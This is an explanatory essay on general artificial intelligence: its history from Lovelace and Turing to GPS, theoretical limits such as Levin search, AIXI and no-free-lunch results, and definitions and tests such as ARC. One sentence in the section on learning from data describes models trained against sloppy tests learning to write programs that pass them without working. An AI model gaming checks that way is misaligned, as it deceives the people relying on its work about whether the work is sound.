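# General artificial intelligence: what it would require, when it might arrive and how it might speed up discovery

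## The idea of a computer that needs only the problem

General artificial intelligence (general AI, or AGI) would be a computer system that could handle roughly the full range of intellectual tasks people can, including ones it wasn't built for. Given a problem, it would work out the solution without anyone first writing a program for that problem. Definitions differ mainly in how many tasks the system must handle and how well. General AI is usually contrasted with narrow AI, which is built or trained for one kind of task, such as playing chess or reading X-rays. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is still narrow AI, because it can do nothing else. Superintelligence means a system that far outdoes the best human minds across nearly all intellectual work.

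Ordinary computing starts from a procedure. A person turns the problem into steps so exact that following them takes no understanding, and the machine carries them out. Suppose a bakery has to deliver bread to six customers and wants the quickest round. A programmer would store the driving time between every pair of addresses in a table, then have the computer generate every possible order of the six stops, add up the times for each, and print the order with the smallest total. The computer can check all 720 orders in well under a second. But the programmer had already decided that a table of times could replace the map, that a route was an ordering of stops, and that "best" meant fewest minutes. If one of the customers is a school that needs its rolls before eight, the program may still send the van there last until someone adds a rule about deadlines. With twenty customers, checking every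 order would take about 77 years at a billion orders a second, so the programmer would have to think of another method.

The baker can also give the same job to an AI system as a plain request. The baker types in the addresses, adds that the school needs its rolls before eight and the van has to be back by noon, and asks for a round. A present-day system can look up the driving times, write and run much the same sort of program the programmer would have written, check the deadlines and return a list of stops. The system still follows a procedure, but the baker doesn't need a person to write it.

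### Lovelace's engine and Turing's child

People have long wanted to drop the programming step and have long doubted that they could. In the 1830s the English mathematician Charles Babbage began designing the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that would take its instructions from punched cards. Nobody built it at full scale, so the main account of its more advanced powers is the notes that Ada Lovelace attached to her translation of an article about the machine, as *Lovelace and Babbage and the Creation of the 1843 Notes* points out.

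In *Notes by the Translator*, Lovelace claimed that the engine could do a wide range of work. The cards specify only the operations, so one set of cards for a formula works for any numbers. In her example of solving ten simultaneous equations, three cards replace 330. She thought the engine might even compose music, if someone could express the relations between pitches in a suitable form. But a person had to work out the order of the operations first. In Note G, the last of the set, she wrote that the engine "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform" but cannot anticipate any truth. The same note explains how the engine would compute a sequence called the Bernoulli numbers. Lovelace chose the formula, assigned the machine's columns and specified the operations in order, including the point where the engine tests a result against zero and either stops or continues. She considered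 this analytical work worthwhile because people do it only once and the engine then saves them many times as much labour.

A century later Alan Turing took up her remark in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950). He proposed a game in which a machine tries to pass for a human in typed conversation, then considered how someone could write the program. He guessed it would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage. Sixty programmers working at his own pace of a thousand digits a day would need fifty years to write it, provided "nothing went into the wastepaper basket".

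Turing's solution was to write a far smaller program, for something like a child's mind, and then teach it. The experimenter would try one child machine, see how well it learned, alter it and try again. This resembles evolution, except that the experimenter can trace the cause of a weakness and need not wait for random mutations. A reward signal would make the behaviour that led to it more likely to recur, and a punishment signal less likely. Turing saw that these signals would not be enough. If the teacher has no other way to communicate, the amount of information the pupil receives cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments, so teaching a single poem would take an absurd number of punishments. The teacher therefore also needs a language for giving orders and stating facts. Turing thought Lovelace's limit looked odd for such a machine, because its teacher would be largely ignorant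 of what goes on inside it. He had little evidence of his own, having taught one child machine a few things by a method he admitted was too unorthodox to count as a success.

John McCarthy's advice taker, proposed in 1958, also relied on language but did not need schooling. Users would tell the program facts in formal logic, and the program would deduce what to do. In McCarthy's example, the user wants to get to the airport. The premises include that the user is at a desk, that the desk and the car are at home, that a person can walk around the home and drive around the county, and that the airport is in the county. The program deduces that the first step is to walk to the car. A user could change what the program does by adding a sentence, without changing the code.

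The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel attacked the idea in the discussion that followed. He argued that a machine with millions of facts in its memory would first have to find the few relevant to the trip, and McCarthy had put off saying how. He also asked why the traveler shouldn't take a taxi or cancel the flight. McCarthy answered that he had simplified on purpose, and that the conceptual difficulties already arose at this small scale. He had not yet begun to program the system, so neither side could point to a result. Bar-Hillel's objection remains a good one, because picking out what is relevant turned out to be among the hardest things to write rules for.

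In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Arthur Samuel (1959) reported that a computer could learn, after 8 or 10 hours of play, to play better checkers than the person who wrote its program. The program looked several moves ahead and scored the boards it reached by adding up measures such as the balance of pieces, each multiplied by a weight. Samuel gave it the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of measures that might matter, and the program had to find the weights.

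Samuel hoped that learning from experience would eventually remove the need for much of the detailed work of programming. He also described a more general approach than his own, a randomly connected network that would learn everything from reward and punishment, but set it aside because the networks people could then build were far too small. His specialised approach worked, but it needed fresh programming for every new application. It also relied on Samuel to specify that having more pieces than the opponent is good. He noted that if this preference were reversed, the program would learn to play better and better "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* describes a much improved program that still could not outplay the masters.

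### The General Problem Solver

Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon aimed directly at generality. They presented the General Problem Solver, or GPS, at a conference in Paris in June 1959, and Computers and Automation (1959) printed their paper the following month. They had asked college students to think aloud while solving logic problems, and wrote GPS to reproduce what the students did.

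Its main method is means-ends analysis. The program compares the current situation with the goal, finds the most important difference, and looks for an operation that reduces it. If that operation can't be used yet, making it usable becomes the new goal. In the paper's example, a parent wants to take a son to nursery school. The difference is one of distance, and a car changes distance. The car won't start without a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, but the shop has to be told that the parent needs one, so the parent looks for a telephone.

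In one logic puzzle from Computers and Automation, for example, GPS has to turn the expression "R, and if not P then Q" into "Q or P, and R", using only permitted rewriting rules.

| Expression in hand | Difference from the target | Rule applied |
|---|---|---|
| R and (if not P then Q) | R is on the left, should be on the right | Swap the two sides of an "and" |
| (if not P then Q) and R | The bracket has "if–then", should have "or" | Rewrite "if not P then Q" as "P or Q" |
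| (P or Q) and R | P and Q are in the wrong order | Swap the two sides of an "or" |
| (Q or P) and R | None | |

The second row omits a failed attempt. The first rule GPS found for changing a connective applies only to expressions containing an "or", and this one had none. To make the rule fit, GPS would have had to remove a difference no easier than the one it was already working on, so it rejected that subgoal and tried the next rule. The solution took 16 goals and subgoals, compared with 33 for a trigonometric identity that GPS proved using the same methods.

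Before any of this could begin, people had work to do. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, listed what GPS requires:

- a description of the solution, or a test for having reached it
- a set of terms for describing the starting point, the goal and everything in between
- the operators, with the conditions under which each one applies
- a set of differences, with tests to detect them
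- a table connecting each difference to the operators that reduce it

Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote down twelve operators and six kinds of difference for logic, and ranked the differences by importance. For trigonometry they supplied new operators and a new table connecting them to the differences. They called GPS general because its core method stayed the same from one subject to the next. This was an advance on their earlier program, whose methods were closely tied to logic. They also thought that a program could infer the table by comparing the two sides of each rule, but people would still have had to supply the operators, the differences and the ranking.

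The nursery school example shows the difficulty more clearly than the logic problems do. The three men expressed some hope that GPS might manage common-sense thinking of that kind. But someone would first have had to describe batteries, telephones, repair shops and what the people in them know, and decide which differences matter, which is most of the thinking.

Simon accepted much of this. He wrote that problems as the world presents them are mostly ill structured, and become well structured only "in the process of being prepared for the problem solvers". His example was an architect designing a house, who has no definite test for a good design and can't list in advance every structure or material that might come up, such as ice or camel's hides. But he denied that such problems need a new kind of machinery. He argued that if all the real work lay in setting a problem up, a second problem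 of the same sort would pose no difficulty. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks search doesn't matter. Logicians who know every rule still find proofs hard, and there are formal limits on what any solver can do. But his argument doesn't cover a change of subject, when the problem has to be set up afresh and GPS leaves that to people. That dependence on people, more than any weakness in means-ends analysis, kept GPS from being general.

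The field mostly went on to build narrow AI. *Intellectual Issues in the History of AI* (Newell, 1983) describes the field as advancing largely by taking up one task after another, with game-playing, theorem-proving and medical diagnosis each forming a separate strand.

### Learning from data

Machine translation shows how learning from examples replaced hand-written rules. Early systems relied on dictionaries and grammar rules written by linguists, and every exception required another rule. From around 1990, researchers used large collections of sentences that people had already translated, and had programs estimate from them which phrases correspond. Neural networks later replaced these methods. A neural network is a long calculation containing many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training means running examples through the calculation, measuring the error, and adjusting each weight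 slightly to reduce it. Samuel's program adjusted the weights on measures he had devised himself, whereas a large modern network has billions of weights and learns the measures during training.

A language model is a neural network that is first trained to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. Software splits an enormous body of writing into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so the penalty is about 0.1 if *p* was 0.9 and about 6.9 if *p* was 0.001. Training lowers the average penalty. This is partly training in imitation, but the text includes worked sums, proofs, repair manuals and computer programs, and a network cannot reliably finish sentences like "twelve loaves at £3 each come to"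 without computing something equivalent to multiplication.

A pretrained model only continues text, so developers train it further to be helpful, using instructions paired with good responses and people's judgements about which of two responses is better. They then apply reinforcement learning to checkable problems, whose proposed answers a computer can test reliably and with little computation, such as formal proofs or programs with tests. Suppose the model makes sixteen attempts at one problem and four pass. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average is 0.25. One common method then adjusts the weights to make each passing attempt more likely, in proportion to 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and each failing attempt less likely, in proportion to 0.25. Over a great many problems, habits that tend to produce right answers, such as splitting a task into parts and going back to check a step, become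 more frequent without anyone having to write them down as rules.

Turing's child machine is recognisable here, and his point about rewards helps to explain why pretraining comes first. A pass or a fail gives at most one bit of information about an attempt that may run to thousands of words, whereas prediction gives a correction at every token. A network with no pretraining would almost never produce a passing attempt, so there would be nothing to reward. Samuel's reversed sign also has a modern counterpart. Training strengthens whatever the checker rewards, so if a program's tests are sloppy, the model learns to write programs that pass them, whether or not the programs work.

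A language model on its own only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by running it in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it and adds the result to the text the model reads next, and the loop repeats until the task is finished. For the bakery, an agent might fetch the driving times, write a short route program, run it, find that the van reaches the school at 8.40, add the deadline and run the program again.

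From a few sentences of English, the agent has drawn up its own description of the problem, operators and test, the things on Simon's list that people had to supply to GPS. It has also ignored countless irrelevant facts about bakeries, which Bar-Hillel doubted a machine could do. People still only partly understand how the weights achieve this, much as Turing expected of the teacher. An agent can also set the problem up wrongly, for example by taking "before eight" to mean the evening, and then even a flawless search will produce a useless round.

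### The work that remains

Nobody writes a program for the particular problem, but people, increasingly with AI help, still build the training software, the checkers and the loop. A person who hands a problem to a machine also has some work left to do.

Somebody has to choose the problem. Lovelace noticed that one could run the engine on formulas made up at random and get results nobody would otherwise have thought of, but she considered this hardly more than "philosophical amusement". The issue of Computers and Automation that carried the GPS paper also printed a comment by the astronomer A. Danjon, who thought that a computer would have made it easier for Le Verrier to discover Neptune but would not have spared Einstein the work of conceiving relativity. Danjon was thinking of calculating machines. A present-day system can propose questions as well as work on them, but people still decide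 which answers they want.

Stating the problem can also be difficult. A baker who asks for the quickest delivery round may want the fewest complaints, and may realize this only on seeing a round that leaves the best customer until last. An agent can help by asking questions, but it cannot ask about a preference the baker has not yet formed. Similarly, Simon's architect builds a model of the house partly to see relations among the parts that were not visible in the plans.

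How hard an answer is to judge depends on the problem. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, so a person need only confirm that the theorem is the one they meant. The baker can try the delivery round tomorrow morning. A house is much harder to judge from the drawings. Simon remarked that Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs often leaked, though Wright presumably didn't intend them to.

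## What theory says about solving any problem

An agent can write and run a route program for a bakery without anyone building a new computer for the job. Alan Turing explained why in *On Computable Numbers* (1936), before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer. The paper also showed that some questions have no general method of solution. Later theorists asked how long a machine that started with no knowledge of a problem would take to solve it, and their findings help explain why today's systems need so much training.

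### One machine for every program

Turing imagined a device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time, following a finite table of rules. A rule might be "in state 3, on reading a 1, write a 0, move one square left and go into state 7". Machines for different tasks, such as adding numbers or sorting names, have different tables. But a table is a list of symbols, so it can be written on a tape too. Turing designed a single machine that reads such a tape, looks up the rule the described machine would apply next, carries it out and repeats. Given any machine's table and input, this universal machine produces the same output as that machine would. A laptop is a universal machine with limited memory, and its program corresponds to the table on the tape. Computer hardware has therefore been general from the start, so the search for general AI is mostly a search for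 a program.

Textbooks usually present Turing's limit as the halting problem. Suppose a checker could read any program and its input and always predict correctly whether the program will eventually stop. A programmer could then build a contrary program that reads the text of any program and runs the checker to predict whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. If the prediction is that it would stop, the contrary program runs forever. Otherwise, the contrary program stops. When the contrary program is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what the checker predicts about it. The prediction is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist.

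A perfect checker could have settled Goldbach's conjecture, for example, without any number theory. A program of a few lines can go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that isn't the sum of two primes. It stops only if the conjecture is false, so the checker would settle the conjecture by determining whether the program ever stops.

Still, the theorem only rules out a single program that gets every case right. A program may get most practical cases right and return no answer for the rest, and programmers use such tools every day. The theorem also doesn't show that machines are less capable than people, because nobody has shown that people can decide every case.

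The physicist Roger Penrose thinks people do have an advantage over machines. He relies on Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. Mathematicians, he argues, can see that the statement is true. Guerzhoy (2026) notes in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that Penrose allows thought may be some kind of computation, but not one a Turing machine could carry out. The weakness in his argument is that mathematicians can show only that the statement is true if the system is consistent, and a machine can show that too. People have no infallible way of telling which systems are consistent, and some very good logicians have proposed systems that turned out to be inconsistent.

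*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) defends a different claim of impossibility, that general AI would require modelling systems that mathematics cannot adequately model. The essay sets out the main opposing argument, which is that brains are physical and computers can simulate physical systems, so a computer can in principle do whatever a brain does. The claim that computers can simulate physical systems is a hypothesis about physics, not a theorem, though nobody has yet found a physical process that computes something a Turing machine can't. The argument also doesn't address how much computation the simulation would take, which is most of the difficulty.

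### Searching through every program

Suppose someone has two methods for solving a problem and doesn't know which is faster. Hutter's guide *Algorithmic Information Theory* points out that running both at half speed takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone. In the early 1970s the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin extended this idea to all possible programs. Levin recalls in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* that the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov was not impressed. Levin published the result mainly because trouble with the authorities threatened to stop him from publishing anything.

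*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes the method, which works on problems whose answers can be checked. The computer runs every program at once and gives a program of *L* bits a 2^−L share of the time. The shares add up to no more than 1 if no complete program in the programming language is the beginning of another. Whenever a program prints something, the checker tests it, and the search ends at the first correct answer. If some program of *L* bits would solve the problem in *T* steps, including the check, the search needs at most about 2^L × *T* steps.

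Suppose a solver needs a million steps and a machine does 10^18 steps a second, roughly the speed of the largest scientific supercomputers.

| Length of the solver | Steps the search needs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 bits | 10^15 | about a millisecond |
| 60 bits | 10^24 | about 13 days |
| 80 bits | 10^30 | about 38,000 years |
| 100 bits | 10^36 | about 40 billion years |

A hundred bits is about twelve typed characters, and even a crude route program for the bakery would be far longer than that. Faster hardware hardly helps, since a machine a thousand times as fast can find programs only ten bits longer in the same time. Theorists still call Levin's search optimal because the factor 2^L depends on the solver and not on the size of the problem. However large the problem gets, no other method can be faster by more than a fixed factor, though that factor is enormous.

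Levin's search needs the checker to pick out the right answer, because most programs that print anything print nonsense. The baker can easily check that a round takes under 55 minutes by adding up the driving times. Confirming that a round is the shortest possible is much harder, because the baker has to rule out all the others. The only way to test whether customers will like a round may be to try it for a month, and the search would have to do that for a vast number of bad rounds.

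Hutter replaced the checker with proofs. The computer spends a tenth of its time looking for proofs that some program computes exactly what the problem specifies within a stated time limit, a tenth calculating those limits, and the rest running the program with the lowest limit found so far. Apart from the time spent calculating the limits, this takes at most five times the time limit of the best provably correct program, plus a constant. The constant roughly doubles with each extra bit in the proof, so the method is no more practical than Levin's.

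The question of whether there is always a method much better than blind search is close to P versus NP, the most famous question in computer science. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) informally describes P versus NP as whether everything that can be verified efficiently can also be computed efficiently. Most researchers believe the answer is no, but the same post says AI and other advances in computing have brought most of the benefits people expected if the answer were yes. This is possible because the theoretical question covers the worst cases, while people mostly need to solve easier ones.

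### What past experience is worth

Levin's factor of 2^L assumes that the searcher has no idea which programs are promising. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* describes a version in which each program gets a share of the time equal to the probability the searcher assigns to it. If a program has a probability of one in a thousand, the search takes about a thousand times the program's own running time to finish running it, whatever its length.

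Achille and Soatto (2025) apply this idea to language-model agents in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*. They prove that the base-2 logarithm of the largest possible speed-up from training equals the number of bits of information that the training data share with the solution. Each shared bit can therefore halve the search time. If training supplied 70 bits of a 100-bit solver, a search that would have taken 40 billion years could take a millisecond. A language model trained on proofs and programs can be thought of as dividing search time very unevenly, with most going to steps that resemble ones that worked before.

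Their result implies that a rising success rate alone doesn't demonstrate insight, because a system with a checker and unlimited compute can solve everything by brute force and learn nothing. Achille and Soatto would rather count successes per unit of time or compute. They prove this only for problems whose answers can be checked, and leave aside cases where the machine must also learn what counts as a good answer.

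Levin suspects that people have a built-in, efficient general method of guessing, since brains that evolved for jumping in trees have proved Fermat's Last Theorem. He admits this is only a feeling. Mathematicians also spend decades learning from other people's proofs, and it is hard to say how much of their speed is built in and how much comes from the kind of time saving through learning that Achille and Soatto describe.

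### Ideal learners

In many problems, an answer can be checked only after the decision is made. A baker, for example, has to guess how many loaves tomorrow's customers will want. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed an ideal method for prediction. It uses programs written by tossing a coin for each bit, so that any particular program of *L* bits turns up with probability 2^−L. Solomonoff's probability for a sequence is the chance that such a random program prints something that begins with it. After 0101010101, a short program that prints "01" forever is much more probable than a longer one that prints those ten digits and then only 1s, so the method gives 0 a higher probability than 1 as the next digit.

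*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives the guarantee that makes Solomonoff's method of prediction attractive. If a computable process generates the data, and a predictor that already knew the process would make *E* errors, Solomonoff's method makes at most *E* plus some multiple of the square root of *E*.

Marcus Hutter turned this predictor into an agent called AIXI. At each step the agent acts, then receives an observation and a numerical reward. AIXI considers every environment that could have produced its history so far and gives more weight to simpler ones. It works out what might follow each possible action, including its own later actions, and then takes the action with the highest expected total reward. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) presents AIXI as a mathematical model of a superintelligent agent.

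Shane Legg and Hutter used the same ingredients in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) to define a score for any agent:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, meaning a rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a maze or a card game, which answers each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate.
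- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in μ, with an upper limit on the total.
- Υ is the agent's score.

*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) describes the formula as a measure of performance across all computable environments, with simpler ones counting for more. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of about a thousandth, and one with a 20-bit description about a millionth. An agent that could only run a hospital would score almost zero, because a hospital takes a great many bits to describe. AIXI gets the highest possible score by definition.

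Nobody can compute any of this exactly, because of the halting problem. To find Solomonoff's probability for a sequence, a computer would have to know which programs will ever print it. A program that has printed nothing after a trillion steps may print the sequence on the next step or never. The same problem applies to K(μ), because a shorter program that is still running might turn out to simulate μ.

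A computer can approach Solomonoff's probability from below by adding each program's contribution as it is found, but it can't determine how close it has come. Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI is harder to compute, since no ordinary program can produce a series of guesses that is sure to settle on AIXI's choices. This is partly because no program can always tell whether two actions are exactly equally good. Such a program does exist for an agent that comes within any chosen small margin of the best, but it doesn't indicate when its current guess is good enough to act on. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) therefore calls the Legg–Hutter score unsuitable for testing real agents directly.

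Even without these obstacles, the score would not account for how long an agent takes to think. Legg and Hutter left this out on purpose, calling the addition of resource limits to the definition "either superfluous, or wrong". Achille and Soatto think that time is what makes intelligence necessary. Legg and Hutter's choice is reasonable if the aim is to define perfect general ability. But if the question is whether people can build such a machine, Achille and Soatto are surely right, because under the Legg–Hutter score an agent that needs 40 billion years per move does as well as one that makes the same moves at once.

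### No free lunch

A critic may ask why Solomonoff's method should favour simple patterns. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997), David Wolpert and William Macready proved that without some such preference, no search method beats any other. Their theorem covers every function that assigns one of a finite set of scores to each of a finite set of candidate solutions. A search method tries one candidate at a time, uses the scores so far to choose the next, and never repeats a candidate. When all the functions are weighted equally, any two methods have, on average, the same chance of producing any given sequence of scores after any given number of tries. They therefore do equally well on any measure that depends only on those scores.

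For example, if there are three candidates and each scores 0 or 1, there are eight possible functions. Every method finds a 1 on its first try for four of them and within two tries for six, however it chooses the second candidate. Across all eight functions, the first score gives no information about the second.

However, people don't encounter all possible functions equally often. Most possible functions are noise, with no description shorter than a complete list of their values, whereas real problems have structure. For example, two delivery rounds that differ only in the order of two neighbouring houses take nearly the same time, so a program can start with a decent round and improve it by small changes. If the times were assigned at random, swapping the two houses could turn a 50-minute round into a nine-hour one.

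Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, gives the example of convolutional networks, whose design suits natural images and makes the networks easy to train on them. He also follows Hume in treating the success of learning from experience as a fact about our universe rather than a truth of logic. That seems the right way to interpret the theorem. It shows that a general solver has to assume something about what problems will be like, and that assumption has held so far.

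The shared structure doesn't have to be simple. A complex structure is harder to learn, but learning it can save more search. Achille and Soatto proved that experience can never save more bits of search than the length of the shortest program for the process that generates the problems and the data. If that program were 50 bits long, experience could save at most 50 bits.

### Is human thought too hard to learn?

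Shared structure is no use if learning it takes too long. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that this is the case for human thought. They grant that thinking is a form of computation, and they give an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, very generous conditions. Ingenia can draw flawless examples of situations and of what people do in them, and may use any learning method, present or future. The task is to find a program, within some size limit, that does slightly better than chance:

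Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here A(s) is the program's behaviour in a randomly drawn situation *s*, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains those a person might show in *s*. The fraction is the success rate of random guessing. The margin ε(n) may shrink as the number of bits *n* in a situation's description grows, but no faster than one over some fixed power of *n*. Ingenia's method doesn't have to succeed every time.

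The proof relies on a problem that Shuichi Hirahara had already proved intractable, meaning that the computation any method needs grows explosively with the size of the problem. Someone is given samples of inputs and outputs and must tell which of two promised cases holds: either a small, fast program predicts the outputs perfectly, or no small program does noticeably better than a coin toss. If Ingenia had a fast learning method, anyone could run it on the samples, test the resulting program on fresh ones, and see whether it beat chance. That would solve Hirahara's problem quickly, which is impossible, so Ingenia's method can't exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, and that the impressive ones are "decoys".

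Guerzhoy's objection, published in *Computational Brain & Behavior* in 2026, concerns the source of the examples. In Hirahara's problem, they can come from any source that a fast program can sample, including a cipher designed to look like noise. Ingenia's examples come from people. A method that learns from people may well fail on ciphers, in which case it wouldn't solve Hirahara's problem and there would be no contradiction. Guerzhoy also points out that every step of the proof would still hold if "human behaviour" were replaced with "the labels in ImageNet", a standard collection of photographs, even though neural networks learned to classify those photographs years ago.

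A defender of the proof could argue that some human behaviour involves ciphers, because people can work through one by hand. Guerzhoy answers that they would need pen and paper, and that learning may become much easier if the examples include the working. He doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable. But his objection defeats the current proof, which shows only that no fast method learns from every possible source. Even a repaired proof might not apply to general AI, which has to solve the problems people solve but doesn't have to behave like them.

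In the 2026 paper, Guerzhoy also argues from evolution that if no physical process could produce human-level language with feasible resources, then either P = NP or the appearance of people was an extremely unlikely accident. This argument doesn't quite hold, because intractability concerns how the required resources grow as problems get larger, and evolution had to produce only one species with brains of a limited size. But the same point also weakens the original claim, because a theorem about growth doesn't by itself determine the resources needed to build one machine.

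### Stating the problem

Hutter remarks that his fast algorithm does not help with poorly specified problems, and Simon observed that most problems start out poorly specified. Some critics doubt that not having to write a program saves much work if someone still has to state completely what they want.

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued in the late 1970s, in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, that formal notation keeps the difficulties of instructing computers manageable, since a few simple rules exclude all sorts of nonsense. People who wanted to use English instead assumed that the notation caused those difficulties. Dijkstra wrote that ordinary language makes it easy to produce "statements the nonsense of which is not obvious". He thought Greek mathematics got stuck because it stayed verbal and pictorial, and that schoolchildren can now do with symbols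 what once took a genius. He also warned that changing how people and machines communicate can add work on both sides instead of moving it from one to the other.

The physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram ran into the same difficulty while writing exercises for a programming textbook. In *AI & The Future Of Civilization*, Wolfram (2016) says the early exercises, such as making a list of the numbers from one to ten, were easy to put into English. By the end of the book he knew exactly what code he wanted, but his English descriptions of it had begun to read like a patent. He argues more broadly that machines can increasingly carry out goals but don't have our goals to begin with, because those come from our particular biology and history.

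A solver can meet Dijkstra's objection by working out what a request leaves unsaid, or by asking. The request has to supply only the bits of information that the solver's background knowledge doesn't, so the baker doesn't need to explain that vans use roads or that the bread has to be on board before the van leaves. Each yes-or-no question can at best halve the number of things the baker might mean, so twenty well-chosen questions could distinguish about a million possibilities.

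Dijkstra was thinking of a machine that faithfully carries out whatever nonsense it receives, not a solver that asks questions. But such a solver can still misread the request, so some of his worry still applies. A misreading hardly matters for a delivery round, but engineers will still want an exact statement they can inspect for software that controls an aircraft, whoever or whatever drafts it. The reply is weaker against Wolfram's argument, because a solver that correctly infers what the baker wants still gets its goal from the baker.

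Theory shows that a general problem solver with no prior knowledge would need far more computation than anyone could supply, and that relevant knowledge can reduce that computation by enormous factors. It does not establish when general AI will arrive. A forecaster can't derive a date from Levin's bound because nobody has measured how many bits it takes to specify a solver for a task such as running a chemistry laboratory, or how many of those bits the available training data can supply.

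## Definitions and tests of general ability

To forecast general AI, people also have to agree on what would count as its arrival. Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997 for systems that would rival the human brain in complexity and speed and could be used in any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined the term independently in 2001. Definitions have multiplied since. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists eight for general AI and closely related targets, and a system could meet some of them while plainly failing others.

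### Four kinds of definition

Economic definitions are based on the work a system can do. OpenAI's charter describes general AI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Sarma and colleagues point out that this leaves open which tasks count and how many make up "most". The system needs a capable robot body if cooking, nursing and building count, but not if only desk work does. Surveys of researchers often use a stricter standard, such as every task or every occupation. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly considered a purely financial test of $100 billion in profit. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues reject such tests because a narrow technology such as the iPhone can also earn billions.

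"A Definition of AGI" sets a cognitive standard, requiring an AI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across the main human mental faculties. A system that did the work of a thousand accountants but couldn't remember yesterday's conversation would not qualify.

Some definitions of general AI are based on how well a system learns, not on what it can do at the start. For example, the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs tests of AI reasoning, defines general AI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person.

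Some definitions grade general ability on a scale instead of setting a single threshold. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates performance as emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso or superhuman. Competent means at least as good as the median skilled adult, expert means at least the 90th percentile, and virtuoso means at least the 99th. The paper rates breadth separately, so a chess program can be superhuman but narrow. It classed the ChatGPT of 2023 as general but only emerging. Another scale covers how much autonomy people give the system.

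| Kind of definition | What the system must have | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Reliable performance across most paid work | Human-like faculties, fast learning |
| Cognitive | Every main mental faculty, including lasting memory | Specialist job skills, a body |
| Learning-based | Quick mastery of unfamiliar tasks | Existing expertise |
| Graded | A stated percentile over a stated range of tasks | Any single threshold |

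Forecasters who share a definition can also disagree about timing. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is widely used and when it measurably affects society. A computer scientist who expects general AI to exist by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

### Chollet's measure and the ARC tests

The learning-based approach owes most to the AI researcher François Chollet. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a known task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can buy as much skill as they like with built-in knowledge or training data. He proposed to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In simplified form:

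intelligence = average over tasks of [skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

- Priors are the part of the solution the system already has before it starts learning the task.
- Experience is the relevant information it receives while learning.
- Generalisation difficulty is how much of the solution the training examples leave the system to work out.

If two systems start with the same knowledge and learn to plan delivery rounds equally well, one from ten sample rounds and the other from ten million, the first gets a far higher score on Chollet's measure. Chollet defined its components using the lengths of shortest programs, so, like Legg and Hutter's measure, it can't be computed exactly.

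Chollet disagreed with Legg and Hutter about scope. They wanted one scale for all computable environments, while he thought a test had to start from some range of tasks, and that human tasks are the only range people can yet assess meaningfully. He also wanted people and machines to compete on equal terms. His tests therefore leave out words, arrows and pictures of cats, and rely only on knowledge that infants seem to be born with: that objects persist and don't pass through each other, that some things pursue goals, and a little counting and geometry.

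Chollet's first test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one public puzzle, the first grid has green lines on a black background, and the rule is to fill in yellow every area that the green completely encloses. People take about 30 seconds to do an average puzzle. In a 2024 study by LeGris and colleagues, which *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes as a robust human baseline, participants solved about 64% of the public evaluation puzzles on average.

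The winner of the first ARC contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written grid operations, a simple method related to Levin's search. Making language models bigger barely raised scores. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that scores rose once systems used more computation on each puzzle, at first by adjusting their weights on its examples and later by reasoning at length before answering. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grid format but combined several rules in one puzzle, and people needed about 300 seconds per puzzle.

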